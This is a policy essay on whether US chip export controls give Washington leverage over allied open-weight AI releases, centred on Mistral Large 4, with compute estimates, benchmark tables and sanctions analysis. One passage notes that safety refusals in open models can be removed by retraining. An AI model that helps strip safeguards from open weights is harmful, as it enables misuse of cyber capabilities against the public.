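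The hardware provides a rough check. Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* reports that training took two months on about 4,000 chips. At 40 percent of peak speed, a Grace Blackwell chip performs about 9 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 3,800 of them could have performed at most

3,800 × 9 × 10^14 × 5.2 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

The estimate is half of that. This is plausible, because large mixture-of-experts models often run below 40 percent and no cluster trains without interruption.

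An H100 at the same share of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Ten thousand of them would finish a run like Mistral's in

9 × 10^24 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 2.2 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 26 days. The same method gives times for other clusters.

| Cluster | Run like Mistral Large 4's | Run of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 3,800 Grace Blackwells (Mistral's) | 30 days | 11 months |
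| 10,000 H100s | 26 days | 9½ months |
| All of Alps | 24 days | 9 months |
| 13,800 GB300s (Mistral's reported order) | 8 days | 3 months |
| 50,000 H100s (roughly the 2025 country cap) | 5 days | 58 days |

These times cover only one successful run. After it, developers use reinforcement learning: the model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. Writing an attempt takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and learning from it takes another six, so a token costs at least a third more than in ordinary training. Mistral did three more weeks of this after the preview. If it had used all 3,800 chips at 40 percent of peak speed, this would have added

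3,800 × 9 × 10^14 × 1.8 × 10^6 ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations.

The true figure is probably lower, because chips usually run less efficiently when a model is generating text, but it could still easily bring the total above 10^25.

Failed runs and experiments don't count toward the finished model's training compute, but they occupy the same chips. If a laboratory spends twice as much computing on them as on the final run, the 10,000 H100s would need about 77 days for the whole project, and the 50,000 would need almost six months to produce a model at 10^26 operations.

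Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk even if the weights are open. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery, though it is reviewing the threshold. Özcan and colleagues report that Mistral has committed to the EU's voluntary code of practice. If Washington asked Mistral to test a model of this size before release, the Commission could already demand part of what it was asking for.

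### What a refusal of new chips would reach

The United States cannot withhold chips that a laboratory already has. If BIS had cut off Mistral's chip supply in September 2026, the company could still have finished and published Large 4.

Mistral's next generation of models is more exposed to a US refusal to export chips. Mistral trained its previous flagship, Large 3, on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s. It used almost three times as much computing power for Large 4. Another increase of that size would take about 11,000 Blackwell chips, which the reported Paris order would cover. If those chips have already arrived, a refusal might not hurt Mistral until the generation after next, but otherwise it would hurt immediately.

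Mistral could meanwhile keep improving its models on existing hardware. In the three weeks after the preview, Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line programming, rose from 28 to 41 percent without a new generation of chips. Reinforcement learning now accounts for much of the progress in this kind of work, so a cluster that gets no new chips falls behind more slowly than its age suggests.

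Chips also wear out. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory stopped the run about 220 times in 54 days. As a yearly rate, that is

(220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9 percent.

An annual loss of 9 percent is an upper estimate of permanent losses, because operators can repair or restart many faulty chips. Even at that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips with no replacements would have about 7,500 left after three years. Withholding spare parts and technical support would slow a laboratory but would not stop a release planned for next month.

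Rented computing is more vulnerable than owned chips because a cloud company can end a contract or refuse to renew it. Cohere would be most exposed if the US government persuaded CoreWeave to do either. Upstage rents in South Korea, so the US government would first have to make a Korean supplier fear losing access to future chips. Even then, Upstage could publish a model it had already trained.

If a laboratory such as Mistral expected BIS to refuse it chips because of a finished model, it would have a reason to publish the weights immediately and negotiate afterward, since BIS cannot undo a download. A condition on chip exports would therefore work best if the laboratory accepted it before training.

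Allied countries also supply things that American chip companies need. Punto Informatico's *Mistral Large 4, il modello AI con cui l'Europa sfida USA* reports that the Dutch company ASML led one of Mistral's recent funding rounds and Samsung led the latest. ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chip circuits, and Samsung and its Korean rival SK Hynix make most of the fast memory in Nvidia's AI chips. Neither ASML nor Samsung is likely to stop selling to American customers over a French model, but their governments could help less with American controls on China.

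### Chips from other suppliers

A laboratory could escape these conditions by training on chips that the US government does not control. Buying from AMD or renting Google's chips would not help, since both companies are American.

Huawei's Ascend chips are the most developed alternative. In 2025 Huawei reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model, on about 6,000 of them. The training ran at 30 percent of the chips' peak speed, not far below the 40 percent assumed above for Nvidia's chips. But that August the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and had gone back to Nvidia for training.

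The evidence from November 2026 is about running models, which is easier than training them from scratch. On the day Moonshot AI released the weights of its new open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Huawei announced that its systems could run it, according to IT之家's *华为宣布昇腾 0 Day 支持 Kimi K3.1 Pro 推理部署，2.8 万亿级 MoE 模型能力再进阶* (2026). Moore Threads, another Chinese chip designer, also reported same-day support, according to IT之家's *Day-0 支持*. An American accusation that Moonshot used restricted GB300s through a data center in Thailand, if true, would suggest that even a leading Chinese laboratory still wants Nvidia chips. BIS was reportedly investigating in July, and a Chinese embassy spokesperson called the accusations unfounded.

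Given BIS's May 2025 guidance on Huawei's chips, an allied lab that switched to Huawei's Ascend line might also lose its remaining supply of American chips before it learned to train models well on Ascends.

Korean companies have made progress with chips for running models. In July 2025 LG adopted a chip from the Korean startup FuriosaAI to run its EXAONE models, after testing it for seven months. Rebellions in Korea, Axelera in the Netherlands and VSORA in France also concentrate on chips for running models. None of these companies has shown that its chips can support a training run as large as Mistral Large 4's. BIS can also claim jurisdiction over their more powerful chips, as it can over Nvidia's.

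Korean chips could still weaken US leverage a little. A laboratory that used them to serve its customers could use all its Nvidia chips for training, so a fixed supply of Nvidia chips would last longer.

### Learning from stronger models

A laboratory can also save computing by building on someone else's model. It can distill useful methods from a stronger model into a new one, which takes much less computing than discovering them. If the stronger model's weights are public, the laboratory can instead train that model further.

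Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 104 billion active parameters. Further training on a trillion tokens would take

6 × 1.04 × 10^11 × 10^12 ≈ 6 × 10^23 operations,

which Mistral's 3,800 chips could complete in about two days at 40 percent of peak speed, or perhaps a week under realistic conditions. A laboratory without new chips could therefore offer a competitive model for years, as long as somebody else kept publishing good ones.

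Developers that build on another company's model give up independence. Mistral advertises Large 4 as "trained from scratch on European infrastructure", which it could not say about an adapted Chinese model. South Korea's government dropped Naver from its national model program in January 2026 after finding that the company had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Moonshot's license also requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to K3.1 Pro and have more than $20 million in annual revenue, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Distilling an American closed model could violate its terms of service and start the dispute with Washington that the laboratory wanted to avoid.

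For the next year or two, allied laboratories that want to train their own large models have no good replacement for American chips. Without new deliveries, they could keep publishing models by using the chips they already have or by building on other people's models.

### What anyone can already download

Even if chip dependence forced Mistral to hold back a model, people could download a Chinese one. The effect of withholding it would depend on how the two models compared.

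Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, combines scores from several tests into an Intelligence Index. The table shows results from version 4.3.2, as reported in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026).

| Model | Country | Total and active parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | China | 1.0 trillion / 42 billion | 46 |
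| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | China | 753 billion / 40 billion | 45 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | China | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | 44 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3-Flash | China | 320 billion / 18 billion | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 552 billion / 16 billion | 39 |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | France | 1.05 trillion / 49–52 billion | 38 |

Artificial Analysis called the preview the most intelligent model from outside the United States and China, but it scored below at least five Chinese models whose weights were already public.

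Mistral published an improved version and called it the best open-weight model for coding. It scored 41 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one point above GLM-5.3. The lead lasted six days, until Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) had already measured that model at 67 percent. Mistral's claim was debatable even before then. In its chart for another coding test, FrontierCode 2.0, Mistral reported 19.7 percent for its own model and 19.3 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but Artificial Analysis gave a newer DeepSeek version 28. Differences in the software around the models may account for some of that gap.

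On October 27, Artificial Analysis replaced its index with version 5, which uses harder and mostly private tests. GLM-5.3's score fell from 45 to 32 because the scale changed, not because the model got worse. It still shared first place among models whose weights were then public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, and Moonshot released its weights the following week. Artificial Analysis did not include Mistral in the headline results for version 5. Unless Mistral's extra training put it far ahead of GLM-5.3 overall, the best Chinese open model now leads the best allied one by more than ten points.

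Stopping Mistral's release would have kept little hacking ability out of circulation, even though cybersecurity is where Mistral has the strongest claim to add something new. The released version of Large 4 scored 51 on a cyber index, behind two other open models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56 and DeepSeek's latest version at 57. The preview scored 82 percent on one test in that index, CyberGym-E2E, which involves finding, reproducing and repairing flaws in real software. Mistral called this the highest score of any model, but the comparison with leading closed models is misleading because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 declined some of the tasks and scored 0 and 1 percent. On another test in the index, Astra scored more than twice as high as Mistral's model.

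Mistral reports that the released model refuses 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests, more than any other open model it tested. These refusals are useful against careless or unskilled users, but less so against someone who can retrain the model to remove them.

### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models were far behind closed ones, fewer dangerous capabilities would depend on whether developers publish their weights. Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58, 12 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro and 26 above the best models with public weights at the time. On version 4.3, the gap between the best open and closed models was 3 points. The gap grew partly because Artificial Analysis added tests on which open models do badly.

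The gap has probably grown again since. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported a score of 65 for Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2, which would put Kimi 19 points behind if both scores come from the same version.

The gap between open and closed models varies widely by task. Kimi K3.1 Pro led every model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Artificial Analysis's tests. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very difficult academic questions, it scored 37 percent against 68 for Opus 5.5. Moonshot reports scores of 21 percent for Kimi and 42 for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitGym, a test of attacking software, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. On BioMysteryBench, a biology test, Moonshot's figures put Kimi within two points of the best closed model. That test does not measure whether a model can help someone make a weapon, but the result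 gives no reason to assume that open models are far behind in biology generally.

Such gaps are difficult to convert into time. Özcan and colleagues cited a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. That estimate is old, and a single number would hide that Kimi has caught up in some kinds of programming but not in attacking software. A developer whose open model closes the remaining gap in cyberattacks would face a much more serious decision about releasing it than Mistral faced in October.

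### Proposed sanctions on Chinese developers

The US government has considered acting against the Chinese developers directly. Axios reported that the Commerce Department weighed adding several Chinese AI labs to the Entity List in 2025. In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios publicly said that Moonshot had secretly distilled Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for Chinese companies whose distillation amounted to theft.

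A Moonshot executive had denied distillation the day before and credited the company's own architecture. ComplexDiscovery noted that several researchers doubted there had been enough time between Fable 5's public release and K3's completion for distillation on the scale alleged. Nearly 200 American startups asked the administration not to ban Chinese open models, because they would have to pay more for closed ones. By the end of July the threats had not led to formal action, and in November Moonshot was still able to publish K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, an American website.

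An Entity List designation would mainly affect Moonshot's supply of chips, according to ComplexDiscovery. Treasury sanctions could restrict Americans' dealings with the company, perhaps including their use of its models. SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) that an Entity List designation would effectively have barred American companies from using the laboratories' models without a license, but ComplexDiscovery's account fits the law better.

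Neither would remove the existing copies. If Hugging Face had to take down Moonshot's future models, people could get them from Chinese websites. American banks and hospitals would obey sanctions, and many of those in allied countries might do the same to protect their American business, which would give them all more reason to use Mistral. Criminals and hostile states would keep using whichever model worked best. Sanctions could therefore make allied open models more commercially valuable without making limits on them much more useful for safety.

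### When a limit on allied models would still matter

Supporters of a release limit can accept all of this and reply that Chinese models will not always lead in everything. An allied laboratory might, for example, be the first to publish a model that gives real help with a biological weapon. Testing would then have a large benefit until somebody else published the same capability, even if Chinese laboratories led on every general index. Mistral's lead in command-line programming lasted six days, but a lead in a dangerous specialty could last months, which might be long enough to repair software or improve the screening of DNA orders.

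A narrow lead is more likely than a general one. Stock said that Mistral used a third to half as many chips as its Chinese competitors, so it will struggle to beat them in general. It can still concentrate on particular customers and kinds of data, as it did with cybersecurity. But specialized models are harder to control by restricting chips. Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences that American researchers published in 2025, took about 2 × 10^24 operations to train. Mistral's existing cluster could repeat that run in about a week. A limit that began at 10^26 operations would not cover such a model, and refusing Mistral new chips would not stop it from training one.

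China might also restrict its own releases. Moonshot has already taken a small step by removing cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to reduce misuse, according to Metro Libre. The released model solved 81 percent of the problems in one of Moonshot's internal hacking tests, against 90.5 percent for an unrestricted version. But a developer acting alone has limited effect, because anyone who wants a model that is better at hacking can use a competitor's. DeepSeek's open model scored 85.7 percent on the same test, according to Moonshot's own table.

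Beijing could solve that problem for Chinese laboratories by imposing one rule on all of them. Their earlier models would remain available, but Mistral might then publish the strongest new open weights in the world. American open models would not easily take the lead instead. In Mistral's comparison on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the open version of Meta's Muse Spark scored 6 percent. Washington's influence over a few allied laboratories would matter much more in that situation than it does now, but governments that want independence would also resist it more strongly.
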